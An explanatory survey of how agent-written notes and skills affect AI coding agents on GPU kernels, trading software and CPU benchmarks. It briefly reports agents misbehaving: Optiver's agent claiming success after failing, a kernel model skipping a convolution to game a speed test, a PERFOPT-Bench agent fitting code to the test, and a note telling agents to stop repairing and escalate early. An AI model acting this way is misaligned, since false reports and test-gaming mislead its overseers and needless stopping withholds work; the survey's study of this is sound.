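Expert notes are expensive, and many projects have nobody who could write them. A cheaper option is for an agent to write notes on what it learned from one task for the next agent to use. *MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPU kernels. One agent wrote a kernel and took notes, and a fresh agent used the notes to write the same kernel in another programming language. The change in average score ranged from -19% to +29%, depending on the model and the direction of transfer between languages. Even the models that gained on average did clearly worse on some problems.

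### Two versions of each problem

The benchmark has 74 problems from real language-model software, such as computing attention and updating a cache. Each problem has one version that requires kernels in CuTe DSL, a language from NVIDIA, and another that requires kernels in TIRx, which Apache TVM (2026) released in June. Both languages give programmers close control over memory and synchronisation, but code in one doesn't run in the other. In both versions, a program may use ordinary PyTorch operations for part of the work, and how much to do this way is often the most important choice.

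An agent first attempts each version alone. It has 40 minutes and can have its program timed on an NVIDIA B200 up to ten times, but it has no GPU of its own to experiment on. As it works, it keeps notes in a skill file. It is told to record conclusions with evidence, reasons for failures and the conditions under which each finding applies, and not to include code. A fresh agent running the same model then attempts the other version with these notes, but without the first agent's program.

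Chen and colleagues passed on the notes unfiltered, even when the first agent's program didn't work. The notes also didn't always follow the instructions. 70% of them included some guidance about the first language or its tools, which is of little use in the second language.

This is an easier test than giving the second agent a new problem, because everything the first agent learned about the calculation and the GPU still applies. The second agent also benefits from 40 minutes of work by the first. One agent given 80 minutes might do just as well, but the experiment doesn't test this.

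### How the score works

For each problem, the score compares the second agent's program with one that the same model wrote in the same language without notes:

paired ratio = running time without notes / running time with notes

Ratios above 4 count as 4, and those below ¼ count as ¼. If only the attempt with notes produces a working program, the ratio is 4. If only the attempt without notes does, it is ¼, and if neither does, it is 1. The notes count as helpful if the ratio is at least 1.25 and harmful if it is at most 0.8.

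Here is an invented example with four problems:

| Problem | Without notes | With notes | Paired ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 ms | 4 ms | 1.5 | Helped |
| B | 3 ms | 6 ms | 0.5 | Harmed |
| C | 5 ms | 5 ms | 1 | Neither |
| D | Fails | 8 ms | 4 | Helped |

The average change is the geometric mean of the ratios, minus 1:

(1.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 4)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.32, or +32%

Without problem D, the average would be -9%, so a few programs that start or stop working can change it a lot. In the real results, though, about three quarters of the helped comparisons and two thirds of the harmed ones were between two working programs.

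### Results for six models

| Model | CuTe DSL notes, TIRx program: change | Harmed | TIRx notes, CuTe DSL program: change | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.7% | 20.3% | +29.3% | 21.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | +6.7% | 28.4% | +17.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.3% | 21.6% | +11.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.3% | 31.1% | +18.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +4.7% | 21.6% | -2.6% | 24.3% |
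| GLM-5.3-Flash | -19.1% | 44.6% | -0.7% | 31.1% |

Four models gained in both directions. Across all 888 comparisons, the notes helped in 277 and harmed in 223.

Some of the gains depend on a single kind of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's 8.7% gain came entirely from ten problems on low-precision arithmetic, and on the other 64 its score fell by 1.1%. Leaving out each model's best of the six problem types turns four of the five gains from CuTe DSL notes into losses, while all four gains from TIRx notes remain. This may be because every model's working programs were faster in TIRx, so the TIRx notes more often described a good design.

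Each agent attempted each version only once per condition. Two attempts without notes would also differ by 25% on some problems, so the notes didn't cause all of the harm or help.

### When the author did better than the reader

The best predictor of whether notes helped was how well their author had done compared with the attempt without notes. Chen and colleagues sorted programs into those that failed, those less than twice as fast as the PyTorch reference program, and those at least twice as fast.

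| Author's program, compared with the one written without notes | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher group | 71.2% | 8.1% |
| In the same group | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| In a lower group | 10.6% | 53.8% |

An agent can thus do worse after reading notes about a working but slow program if it would have written a much faster one by itself.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the notes had no effect. When an attempt without notes goes badly by chance, the notes' author is more likely to have done better, and almost any second attempt will be an improvement. The opposite happens after a lucky attempt. Running each problem a second time without notes would show how much of the 71% and 54% is due to luck.

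Two other results show that the notes had an effect. When notes in one direction helped, notes in the opposite direction did harm in 41.5% of cases and helped in 23.1%, but the two outcomes should be about equally common if notes made no difference. Program speed also correlated more strongly with the note author's speed when programs were written with notes (rank correlation 0.51) than without them (0.35).

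*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports that the models that perform best on tasks outside GPU programming don't necessarily write the best skills, and that model-written skills lowered results in 25% of the pairings of a writing model and a reading model.

### Unsupported closure

Chen and colleagues also had language models classify the contents of the notes. One category is unsupported closure, a conclusion that rules out an option without enough evidence. For example, an agent may try one version of an idea, see it fail, and write that the idea doesn't work.

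Unsupported closures appeared in 16% of the notes. For five of the six models, they were 7 to 17 percentage points more common in comparisons where the notes did harm than in those where the notes helped. This doesn't prove that the closures caused the harm. An agent with a poor result is probably more likely to conclude that nothing better is possible, and its notes may be unhelpful for other reasons.

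The same mistake occurs in other kinds of work. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a note that instructed agents to stop troubleshooting and refer the problem to someone else after three failed explanations, even when repairs were still available.

Two cases from GLM-5.3 show the difference between a limited finding and an unsupported closure. In both, the author's program worked. The cases concern recurrences, calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Programs that leave a recurrence to PyTorch are often slow because they must start separate operations for every step.

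In problem p68, the case where the notes helped, the first agent could not get the whole recurrence into one kernel in CuTe DSL. Its notes recorded which threads should do which part of the work, a test for locating the fault, and a suspicion that the code was reading from the wrong positions. The second agent used the same division of work, reran the test and fixed the fault. It then completed the single kernel in TIRx.

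In the case where notes did harm, problem p71, the first agent worked in TIRx and left the recurrence in PyTorch. In its notes, it ruled out restructuring the recurrence, but its evidence didn't justify this. The second agent cited the notes and also used PyTorch. It never finished a version of the recurrence in CuTe DSL, although the agent without notes had written one.

GLM-5.3 is the only model for which unsupported closures were equally common in helped and harmed comparisons, so p71 is an example of how the harm can happen and doesn't show how frequent it was.

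DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts at problem p74 show that notes can both help and mislead an agent. Without notes, it wrote the recurrence as a kernel in TIRx and reached 36 times the speed of the reference program. In CuTe DSL, also without notes, it left the recurrence in PyTorch and reached 1.44 times. With the TIRx notes, the CuTe DSL agent built the recurrence into a kernel and beat its earlier result. The CuTe DSL notes, however, included an untested statement that the kernel was not the bottleneck. The TIRx agent quoted this statement, decided that a kernel for the recurrence would probably be slower, and never tried the design it had used without notes.

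Agents tended to be as confident in advice as its author had sounded. On problem p65, the notes described a rewrite as an open hypothesis, tested only on a CPU. The next agent tested it on the GPU before relying on it, and got a faster program. On p09, the notes presented an attention function and its settings as a recipe, although the author's own program had failed. The next agent adopted the recipe within a minute and never looked at the faster function that the agent without notes had found.

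Agents can avoid this problem by recording specific test results instead of general conclusions. For the message-passing program from earlier sections, a note that "a lock-free queue is no faster here" might stop every later agent from trying one. A better note would say that one such queue was 10% slower with eight threads writing to it, and that nobody has tried it with a single writer. This note is a sentence longer, but it leaves the single-writer case open for later agents to test.

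### Why stronger models were misled

Language models also assigned a main cause to 211 of the 223 harmed comparisons. For the three larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, between 65% and 86% of the causes were problems with the notes. Either the agent copied the author's design and stopped looking for a better one, or it relied on a wrong claim that it could have tested. For GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, which had the lowest pass rates without notes, these problems made up only 33% and 6% of the causes. Their harmed attempts mostly failed because of coding errors, trouble with the language's tools or poor use of time. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, problems with the notes made up 39% of the causes, and the most common single cause was breaking the benchmark's rules, usually by including code in a forbidden language.

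A stronger model can carry out nearly any plan, so its results depend largely on the plan's quality, whereas a weaker model may fail to complete even a good plan. Among the weaker models (the three Flash models), the share of attempts that fully followed the notes was 24 to 39 percentage points lower in comparisons where the notes harmed results than in those where they helped. For the larger models, the gap was only 6 to 16 points.

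The classification makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. If an agent both accepted a wrong claim and made a coding error, the coding error counted as the main cause. Weaker models make more of these errors, so some cases in which notes misled them were probably counted as coding errors.

### Errors that pass from one set of notes to the next

The second agent also wrote notes, and these often repeated untested claims from the first agent's notes. Depending on the model, this happened in 17% to 68% of harmed comparisons and 5% to 32% of helped ones. If a project kept such notes in a shared file, a wrong claim could outlast the agent that made it, and later agents might take the repetition as confirmation.

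Deleting the original note may not be enough to remove a wrong rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that the rule influences what an agent does, and that a later agent can learn it again from the record of that work. The paper suggests keeping only the records of what happened. Before each task, the agent can write temporary guidance from relevant records and discard it afterwards.

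The tests covered three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. The average success rate was 49.0% when agents stored general rules, 53.5% when they stored records and used them directly, and 59.9% with temporary guidance. The method also chooses what kind of guidance to write based on past results, which may account for part of the gain. It doesn't remove errors completely, because the records still include actions that bad guidance caused.

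### daVinci-kernel: keeping skills that pass a speed test

Another remedy is to test notes before keeping them. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, did this while training small models to write GPU kernels. The model has several turns to improve each kernel. If its best version is more than 1.2 times as fast as both its first version and the PyTorch reference, it writes a skill describing what made the difference. It then attempts the same problem again with the skill. The system keeps the skill only if

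speedup on the first turn with the skill ≥ the larger of 1.2 and 1.2 × r₁

where r₁ is the first-turn speedup before the skill existed. Suppose the first version was 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch and the best was 1.5 times. With the new skill, the model's first version must reach 1.32 times. At most one skill per problem enters the library.

The table shows how often the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch at each of KernelBench's three difficulty levels. Dr. Kernel is an earlier system trained without skills.

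| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 30.4% | 58.5% | 22.1% |
| daVinci-kernel without skills in training or testing | 34.2% | 65.6% | 21.7% |
| daVinci-kernel with skills in training only | 29.6% | 49.8% | 11.5% |
| daVinci-kernel with skills throughout | 37.2% | 70.6% | 32.2% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the large drop when they withheld the skills from a model that had trained with them. But such a model has learned to depend on skills, so a fairer comparison is with the version that never had skills. Against that version, the skills add between 3.0 and 10.5 points. For the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, the version without skills did better at levels 2 and 3, though the skills led to more kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

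None of these comparisons removes the speed test while keeping the skills, so they don't show how much the test contributes. The test also uses each skill only on the problem that produced it, so it could miss a false claim about an option that the problem doesn't need.

A speed test can also reward a shortcut that has little to do with writing fast kernels. One KernelBench problem applies a large convolution and then two limits to each value x:

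min(x, 0), then raise anything below 0 to 0

The first step leaves no positive numbers and the second leaves no negative ones, so the result is always zero. Given a skill about handling fixed values in advance, the model used this to skip the convolution, which made the program twice as fast. The answer is correct, but the shortcut works only because the problem does no useful work. The skill's example code checks for the same limit of zero, so the skill may have come from this problem or a very similar one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* changed problem sizes and numerical details partly to prevent trivial kernels.

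A second, more useful example is a task that needs a kernel to combine two five-dimensional blocks of numbers. A skill advised the model to treat each block as one long list instead of calculating positions in five dimensions. All eight attempts with the skill were correct, compared with three of eight without it. The correct kernels were about equally fast in both cases, at 1.24 and 1.22 times the speed of PyTorch, so the skill helped by preventing errors.

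### "Learning by Doing": notes from a stronger model's successes

In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) check the task attempts that the notes are based on, rather than testing the notes themselves. They work for Zep AI, which sells the system they evaluate, and their tasks are in banking, office work and phone-style apps rather than GPU programming. A strong model attempts each task, and an external check decides whether it succeeded. Only confirmed successes can support the steps in a skill, though failed attempts can support warnings. Every claim must cite recorded events, and a language model in a separate role checks whether the events support it.

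Claude Opus 5.5 was the teacher. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. Pass rates rose by between 4.5 and 18.8 points in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark. The gain depended heavily on whether the teacher had succeeded, as in these results from the banking benchmark:

| Teacher's successes in four attempts | Tasks | Average gain in points |
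|---|---|---|
| Four | 40 | 17.0 |
| One to three | 27 | 5.0 |
| None | 30 | 0.6 |

This resembles the finding that GPU notes help most when their author did better than the reader. Here the teacher passed more tasks than any of its readers did without skills, and the steps in each skill came only from the teacher's successes.

But the readers repeated the teacher's own tasks, so this mainly tests whether a cheap model can reuse a known solution. Some of the banking skills also contain the names of hidden tools, which include numbers that no agent could guess. An agent normally has to search the bank's documents to find these names, so part of the gain may come from local facts rather than better procedures.

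A test on simulated household tasks is better evidence that such skills carry over to new cases. After Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned from its own successes, its pass rate on tasks in rooms it had not seen rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the prompt already included a worked example of the right kind of task, the rate rose only from 74.6% to 82.8%. Much of the benefit evidently came from knowing the basic steps, which one good example can also supply.

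Skills from a strong model don't always suit a weaker one. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a skill that works well for a strong model sometimes makes a weaker model do worse than it would with no skill. The paper attributes this to steps that the strong model takes without being told, such as inspecting the data first and checking the result. Zep's skills list each step and often what the agent should see after it, which may be why the cheaper models could use them.

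An agent's confirmed success doesn't guarantee that its notes are correct either. The agent that wrote the harmful notes on p71 had a working program. Zep's check of individual claims might have caught the unsupported conclusion in those notes, but Chalef and colleagues didn't test the system without that check.

The system can also introduce an error when it combines correct notes. In one pair of app tasks, the agent had to select songs that were "liked and downloaded" in one task and "liked or downloaded" in the other. The system merged the two procedures into one skill that kept only one of the rules and lost the condition that determined which to use. As a result, two of the nine combinations of model and effort did worse on these tasks.

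## Low-latency trading software

The GPU programmers in the earlier studies wanted a calculation to finish sooner. Programmers of low-latency software, such as systems that react to market prices, also need even the slowest response to be quick. The message-passing program from earlier sections is an example of such software.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of instruction files for low-latency trading software. The evidence consists of trading firms' accounts, instruction files from public projects, and benchmarks in which agents speed up code for ordinary CPUs without expert notes.

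### Keeping delays off the hot path

A processor core can carry out several thousand instructions in a microsecond, so a single wait can take longer than all the useful work on a message. Low-latency programmers try to remove every wait from the hot path. They allocate memory at start-up and reuse it. They avoid locks, which make one thread wait while another uses shared data, and system calls, which are requests to the operating system. They let a separate thread do jobs such as writing the log file.

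Data layout also affects latency. A core can read its nearest cache, a small store of recently used data, in about a nanosecond, while reading main memory takes roughly a hundred times as long. Programmers therefore place data close together in memory if the hot path uses it at the same time. They also pin each busy thread to one core, because a thread that moves has to load its data into the new core's caches.

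Lattice9AI's *NexusFIX* (2026), an open-source library for trading messages in the standard FIX format, combines most of these techniques. The older library QuickFIX allocates memory about 12 times to read a new order, while NexusFIX allocates none because it records where each field is in the incoming data instead of copying it. NexusFIX reads a report on an order in 246 nanoseconds, compared with 730 for QuickFIX. Pinning threads to cores brought a much smaller gain, about 8% in one benchmark.

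Code that is fast in a benchmark can still be slow in use. In Citadel Securities' *How C++26 Helps Prevent Performance Regressions in Low Latency Systems* (2026), Carl Cook warns that unexpected allocations and competition for caches are often invisible in the code and appear only in production. Memory also becomes fragmented over time, and the busiest period is often the end of the trading day, when the program has been running for hours. An agent that runs a two-minute benchmark after each edit would miss a slowdown that takes hours to develop.

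### What the average hides

Suppose that a message usually takes 1 microsecond, but 0.2% of messages take 50 microseconds longer because the program has to wait for memory. The average is

mean = 1 + 0.002 × 50 = 1.1 microseconds

The slowest one in a thousand messages takes about 51 microseconds. Programmers describe such delays with percentiles. The 99th percentile is the delay that 99% of messages don't exceed. Here it is only 1 microsecond, while the 99.9th percentile is about 51. NexusFIX's published results stop at the 99th percentile, so they would not show a delay like this one. According to an article on DZone, a site for programmers, developers of trading systems care about the 99.99th percentile.

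Even several percentiles can mislead an agent. Suppose it makes the usual message 20% faster but doubles the number of slow ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delay | 1.0 µs | 0.8 µs |
| Messages that take 50 µs longer | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 1.1 µs | 1.0 µs |
| 99th percentile | 1.0 µs | 0.8 µs |
| 99.9th percentile | 51.0 µs | 50.8 µs |

The mean and both percentiles improve, although twice as many messages are late. An agent given only these three figures would keep the change. It would reject the change if the test also counted messages that took longer than, say, 10 microseconds.

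A short test can easily miss the slow messages, as with the rare kernel errors described earlier. When 0.2% of messages are slow, a test of 100 messages has an 82% chance of including none of them, and a test of 1,000 still has a 14% chance. Even a test of 100,000 messages has only ten above the 99.99th percentile.

Many simple tests can understate delays because they wait for each message to finish before sending the next. If the program stalls for 50 microseconds, such a test records one slow message. In a real market, messages keep arriving during the stall, so if one comes every 5 microseconds, about ten more have to wait. An engineer who knows this will have the test send messages on a fixed schedule and time each one from when it was due to be sent.

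### A queue between two threads

Many low-latency programs use one thread to receive messages and another to process them, with a queue in between. The queue is a ring of numbered slots with two counters, `head` and `tail`. The writing thread puts a message in the slot at `tail` and then moves `tail` forward. The reading thread takes a message from the slot at `head` and then moves `head` forward. If the counters are equal, the queue is empty. Each thread changes only its own counter, so the queue needs no lock.

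The counters can still slow each other down. Cores exchange memory in fixed blocks called cache lines, often 64 bytes long. Before a core can change a number, it must take sole ownership of the whole line, and the other cores lose their copies. Each counter needs only 8 bytes, so the two could easily end up on the same line. Every time the writer updated `tail`, the reader's core would then lose its copy of `head`, and vice versa. Programmers call this false sharing because the threads compete for a line even though they are changing different data.

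A developer might therefore write in AGENTS.md: "Keep the two counters on separate cache lines." In C++, an agent can follow this rule with one word per counter:

```cpp
alignas(64) std::atomic<std::size_t> head;  // the reader changes this
alignas(64) std::atomic<std::size_t> tail;  // the writer changes this
Message* slots;                             // both threads read this
```

The instruction `alignas(64)` makes each counter start on a new 64-byte boundary. The agent can also add a check that stops the program from compiling if someone later moves the counters together. *Nexus* (2026) describes such a check for a lock in a system for running language models. The lock passed a test with four threads, but the developers claim no speedup because they did not measure the effect of the change separately. An agent could also follow the rule without finding out whether it helped.

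The rule leaves out most of what an expert knows about the problem. Cache lines are 64 bytes on most Intel and AMD processors and 128 on Apple's recent ones. Some Intel processors fetch lines in pairs, so two counters on neighbouring lines can still interfere, and programmers often separate them by 128 bytes there too.

The rule also mentions only the counters, so an agent could follow it and still leave other data on the same cache line as a counter. In the code above, `slots`, the address of the ring, comes directly after `tail` and so shares its line. *Lock-Free SPSC Ring Buffer*, a published queue of this kind, uses the same order. This barely slows that queue, because the reader checks `tail` for every message anyway. A common improvement has the reader remember the last value of `tail` and check again only when it has read everything up to that point. The reader would then still need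 `slots` for every message, and its core would still lose that line each time the writer updated `tail`.

Separation is worthwhile when two threads on different cores use the queue constantly, but it only wastes memory when the queue carries ten configuration changes a day. Expert code rarely states conditions like this one.

Finally, the rule doesn't include a way to detect false sharing, which ordinary tests miss because the results are still correct. On Linux, `perf c2c` can list the cache lines that cores are competing for, if the processor supports it. The agent can also time the queue with and without the separation. It should pin the threads to different physical cores for this test, because many processors can run two threads on one core, where they share the nearest cache and the problem mostly disappears.

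*LitmusKt* (2025) describes a tool that tests how concurrent programs behave when memory operations take effect in an unexpected order. The paper reports that separating data to prevent false sharing could make these rare orders much more frequent. A queue with a hidden synchronisation error might therefore start to fail after an agent makes it faster, so the agent should repeat the correctness tests as well as the timing tests.

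A fuller entry for the message-passing program could look like this (the details are invented):

```
- `MessageQueue`: the reader and writer run on different cores.
  Keep `head`, `tail` and `slots` 128 bytes apart. Our servers have
  64-byte lines but fetch them in pairs.
- After any change, run `bench/queue --cores 2,4` and the thread tests.
  Report the share of messages over 10 microseconds, not just the mean.
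- This does not apply to `ConfigQueue`, which is nearly always idle.
```

Models' training data probably includes many queues with `alignas(64)`, so the short rule may change nothing. The data can't show which cores the threads use, which benchmark to run or which queue is idle. An agent would therefore probably gain more from the longer entry, but this is an inference from the studies in other fields.

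### Optiver's connections to exchanges

The trading firm Optiver has published the most detailed account of agents in this industry, *Engineering the Agentic SDLC* (software development life cycle). It describes how the firm reorganised one recurring job, connecting its systems to a new exchange. Each connection needs a component that logs in, sends and receives regular signals to show that both sides are still connected, and passes messages to the rest of Optiver's software. The work is repetitive, but every exchange differs in small ways, and mistakes are costly.

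A general coding agent got only about halfway. It did not understand the component, could not reliably use the test tools and could not tell when its code was wrong. It filled the gaps with workarounds that a reviewer should have rejected. Optiver attributes most of these failures to the surrounding workflow rather than the model.

Optiver then documented the component and its constraints, how the exchange actually behaves, and its own approach, including how it tests such work and what a good result looks like. The engineers also rewrote the specification to make the order of operations unambiguous, and removed default settings that had silently caused errors later. A program leads the agent through the work in phases and supplies only the information for the current phase, much as Intel's kernel system does for each stage of optimisation.

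Engineers could not get all of this information from documents. An exchange's documentation lists the messages that exist, but not what happens when someone sends them. Optiver therefore built tools that let the agent try things on the live system and record real traffic, so it can observe behaviour that nobody has written down.

Optiver also stopped relying on the agent to judge whether it had succeeded, because it would report success even when it had failed. Automatic checks now determine whether the code builds, whether it passes tests based on the recorded traffic, and whether a complete session works in a test environment. The agent can't move to the next phase until it passes the checks for the current one. It still decides how to implement the protocol and handle unusual cases. People review the architecture, make decisions about risk and do unfamiliar kinds of work.

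Optiver reports that the new process cut the time to connect to an exchange by 75% and the engineering effort by 85%, with about 90% of the output ready for review. The firm changed the documents, the component, the tools and the tests together, so these figures can't show how much the written information contributed. Optiver says that better context, tools and verification together had as much impact as a better model.

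The account also contains no latency figures. Logging in and keeping a session alive mostly require implementing the protocol correctly, which is a different problem from removing a rare 50-microsecond delay. The project is good evidence that agents can do demanding work at a trading firm, but not direct evidence that written instructions can teach an agent to write a faster hot path.

Two other Optiver sources have the same emphasis. In Optiver's *Platform engineering, end to end*, Pat Cooney, its head of platform engineering, says teams need to "externalise" more of their knowledge in a form agents can use, and to think about how they test and oversee the agents. Web Directions' *Close your agentic loop*, a summary of a talk by Moss Ebeling, who leads AI engineering at Optiver Asia Pacific, argues that people who keep telling an agent what it got wrong are acting as its feedback loop and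 should build automatic checks instead.

### Other accounts and public instruction files

*How I Built a Solana Trading System with AI as My Co-Developer* (2026), a developer's account, addresses speed more directly. The developer wrote skill files for several roles, such as a Go programmer and a Rust programmer. The files listed forbidden patterns, including calls that make a hot loop wait, and set performance targets. One also banned an older library in favour of its replacement. The developer credits the files with making Claude Code's output suitable for high-frequency trading, but describes no comparison with code written without them. The target mentioned for the Go code is 10 milliseconds, 10,000 times the usual delay in the example above.

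Man Group, an investment firm, has more than 100 skills for about 750 developers and quantitative analysts, according to Anthropic's *Building signals that trade themselves* (2026). The skills describe how the firm researches trading signals, not how to make software respond quickly.

Some public projects have instruction files with rules for the hot path. The AGENTS.md of an Apache project that converts data to and from a compact format has a rule headed "Protect hot paths". The rule is to avoid allocating memory on every call, creating small temporary objects and adding unnecessary branches (points where the program chooses between two paths). It recommends certain alternatives only "where they fit the language", so the agent has to judge whether they do.

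A proposed file for DPDK, a library that lets programs handle network packets without going through the operating system's kernel, is more specific. Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH v15 1/7] doc*, wrote 1,826 lines of guidance for AI tools that review changes to the library. Most of the rules concern correctness, but one explains when an optimisation is safe. DPDK has a fast function that returns a batch of packet buffers to a memory pool without checking where each buffer came from. It is safe only if the application guarantees that every buffer belongs to that pool and is not in use elsewhere. Otherwise the buffers go back to the wrong pool, which causes hard-to-trace faults. The file names a slower function for mixed batches and shows both in code.

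An agent could easily get this wrong without the note, because the fast function looks like an obvious improvement and a test with a single pool would pass. The entry contains the technique, its condition, the consequence of ignoring the condition and an alternative. Hemminger also leaves out rules that a script already checks, so that the agent doesn't repeat or contradict the script.

Other projects keep such knowledge in documents for human contributors, which agents can also read. Lattice9AI requires contributors to NexusFIX to avoid allocation on hot paths and to include measurements from before and after any performance change. The NexusFIX README also explains why its developers adopted or rejected ideas from 11 other libraries. For example, they judged that the structure of Seastar, a framework for servers with many simultaneous connections, had too much overhead for a single-threaded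 trading path. *Rust*, a guide for developers of the open-source trading platform NautilusTrader, matches many of its conventions to the script or settings file that enforces them.

Instruction files for high-performance computing, which runs large scientific calculations across many processors, need different local information. Cooperative Computing Lab's *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* recommends recording which scheduler assigns jobs to machines, what a typical job looks like and where the results go. It suggests keeping the file to a few hundred lines with clear sections and adding a rule when the same mistake occurs twice. It reports better consistency but warns that the model can still drift from the rules.

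The laboratory's sample file begins with the statement that the agent is an expert in high-performance computing. That statement contains no fact, procedure or condition. The name of the scheduler and a working job script would probably help more, because an agent with the wrong command can't run its program on the cluster.

### Speeding up CPU programs without expert notes

Benchmarks on ordinary processors (CPUs) show what agents can already do without an expert's instruction file. *SWE-Perf* (2025) introduced one of the first of these benchmarks to use whole repositories and found a large gap between models and experts. The gap has since narrowed, though some of the early measurements were unreliable.

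Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the experts' own changes from SWE-Perf and two similar benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, on four kinds of cloud machine. They applied each benchmark's original test of whether a change counts as an improvement:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Still valid in every rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 39 |
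| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 |

In SWE-Perf, the median expert change reduced running time by only 0.03%, so ordinary variation could hide it. At least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert on 384 (85.3%) of the 450 valid tasks in the other two benchmarks. This result takes the best of ten attempts by different systems, so a developer with one agent should expect a lower rate.

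*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, 2026) reports less encouraging results on 102 other tasks from open-source projects. The experts' changes made the programs 15.5 times as fast overall. Letting the models explore the repository and revise their work produced many more correct changes but no improvement in speed.

A newer benchmark shows how well current agents do on complete programs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, gave 16 agents eight hours for each of 32 tasks adapted mostly from supercomputing competitions. The agents could change the code, the compiler settings and the way the program ran. A correct program scored

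score = 1 − (new running time / original running time)

or zero if it was no faster. A program that runs twice as fast therefore scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol was third with 49.2%. Of the 512 results, 472 were correct, so the agents differed mainly in how much faster they made the programs.

Liu and colleagues also examined 480 runs of five of these agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. The speed of a program often depended on details of the machine or on other changes:

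| Program | What differed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GROMACS, which simulates molecules | The same code and vector instructions with one thread or with four | 0.71 or 2.12 times the original speed |
| Palabos, which simulates fluids | The default number of threads or four | 11 minutes or 1.5 seconds |
| QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits | Loading some libraries later, alone or after another change | 1.01 or 6.4 times as fast |
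| SIESTA, which simulates materials | Compiling for the machine's own processor | 662 of 868 results changed until the agent turned off one kind of instruction |

Palabos was slow because the program detected all 192 of the computer's processors and started too many threads for the resources available to it. In another case, an agent optimised a function and then found that the program never called it. Liu and colleagues estimate that in 52% of the runs, the agent's tools revealed a dependency of this kind that affected the speed or correctness of an optimisation.

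Many of these facts would fit in one line of an AGENTS.md, for example "Use four threads. The container reports 192 processors, but that is the host's total." Such a line might help an agent avoid an 11-minute run, although the agent could also learn the fact by experiment, as the Palabos agent evidently did. Instruction files might therefore save time on such tasks more often than they improve the final program, but the benchmark did not test this.

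An instruction file could also encourage agents to measure performance. In the same runs, agents produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast in 11.5% of cases when they used no timing or profiling command, 37.1% when they timed the program, and 44.6% when they also profiled it. But better models may measure more often, and some tasks are easier to measure. After adjusting for both, the average gain in score from timing alone was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from -4.0 to 12.8. Telling agents to always measure may therefore help less than one would expect from the raw figures.

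*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026) reports that capable models asked for parallel C++ produced correct programs in 63–86% of configurations, but several of these programs contained no parallelism. The agents had checked the results but had rarely measured whether the program ran faster with more cores. Agents need to make that measurement, and a short procedure for it would be a natural candidate for a skill.

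A measurement can also lead an agent to fit its code to the test. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one agent studied how the test exercised the program and adapted the code to those conditions. Cui and colleagues excluded such results but admit that the boundary is unclear, because specialising a program for a known workload can be good engineering. A trading firm may well want code for exactly the messages that one exchange sends, so the instruction file would have to state which variations the program must still handle.

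Cui and colleagues also ran a small experiment on passing notes between sessions. An agent improved a program and wrote a document describing what it had tried, and a new session continued from the improved code and the document. The second session made the program faster in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. All of the second sessions had the document, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the extra working time.

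These benchmarks mostly score programs on total running time. A program can score well by using every available core, but in a trading system that might take a core away from a thread that must respond within a microsecond. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed of their code on programming problems, notes that the fastest solutions often use more power, for example because they run on both cores. Success on CPU benchmarks shows that agents can optimise code, but not that they can limit how long its slowest responses take.

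### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic used to give applicants for its performance engineering team a problem that agents can now solve very well. Tristan Hume, who designed the problem, describes the results in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026. Applicants had to speed up a program for an invented processor, which Hume simulated in Python. Like a real AI chip, it could process several numbers with one instruction and carry out several instructions at once, and the programmer had to manage its fast memory by hand. More than 1,000 people took the test.

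*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants, so Hume made the test harder and cut the time limit from four hours to two. A simulator counts the clock cycles each solution takes, and fewer is better. In an ordinary session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles, about the same as the best human result within two hours. With a better harness and many hours, it got down to 1,363. The best human solution without a time limit was substantially faster at the time, but stronger models have appeared since.

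Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped after concluding that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what cycle count was achievable, it thought for a while and found the necessary trick without being told the method. An instruction file might state such a target, which is the kind of note that the sapphire experiments suggested.

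This was a single session, so the model might have found the trick later without the hint. It kept improving in longer runs. The hint may have saved effort rather than given the model an ability it lacked.

Hume also tried to find problems on which people still had an advantage. A new task about rearranging data in memory did not work, because Opus 4.5 solved it given more time to think. Many engineers have faced that problem, and Hume believes the model could draw on their published experience. Puzzles with a tiny, unusual instruction set were harder for the model, and Hume's colleagues could still beat it.

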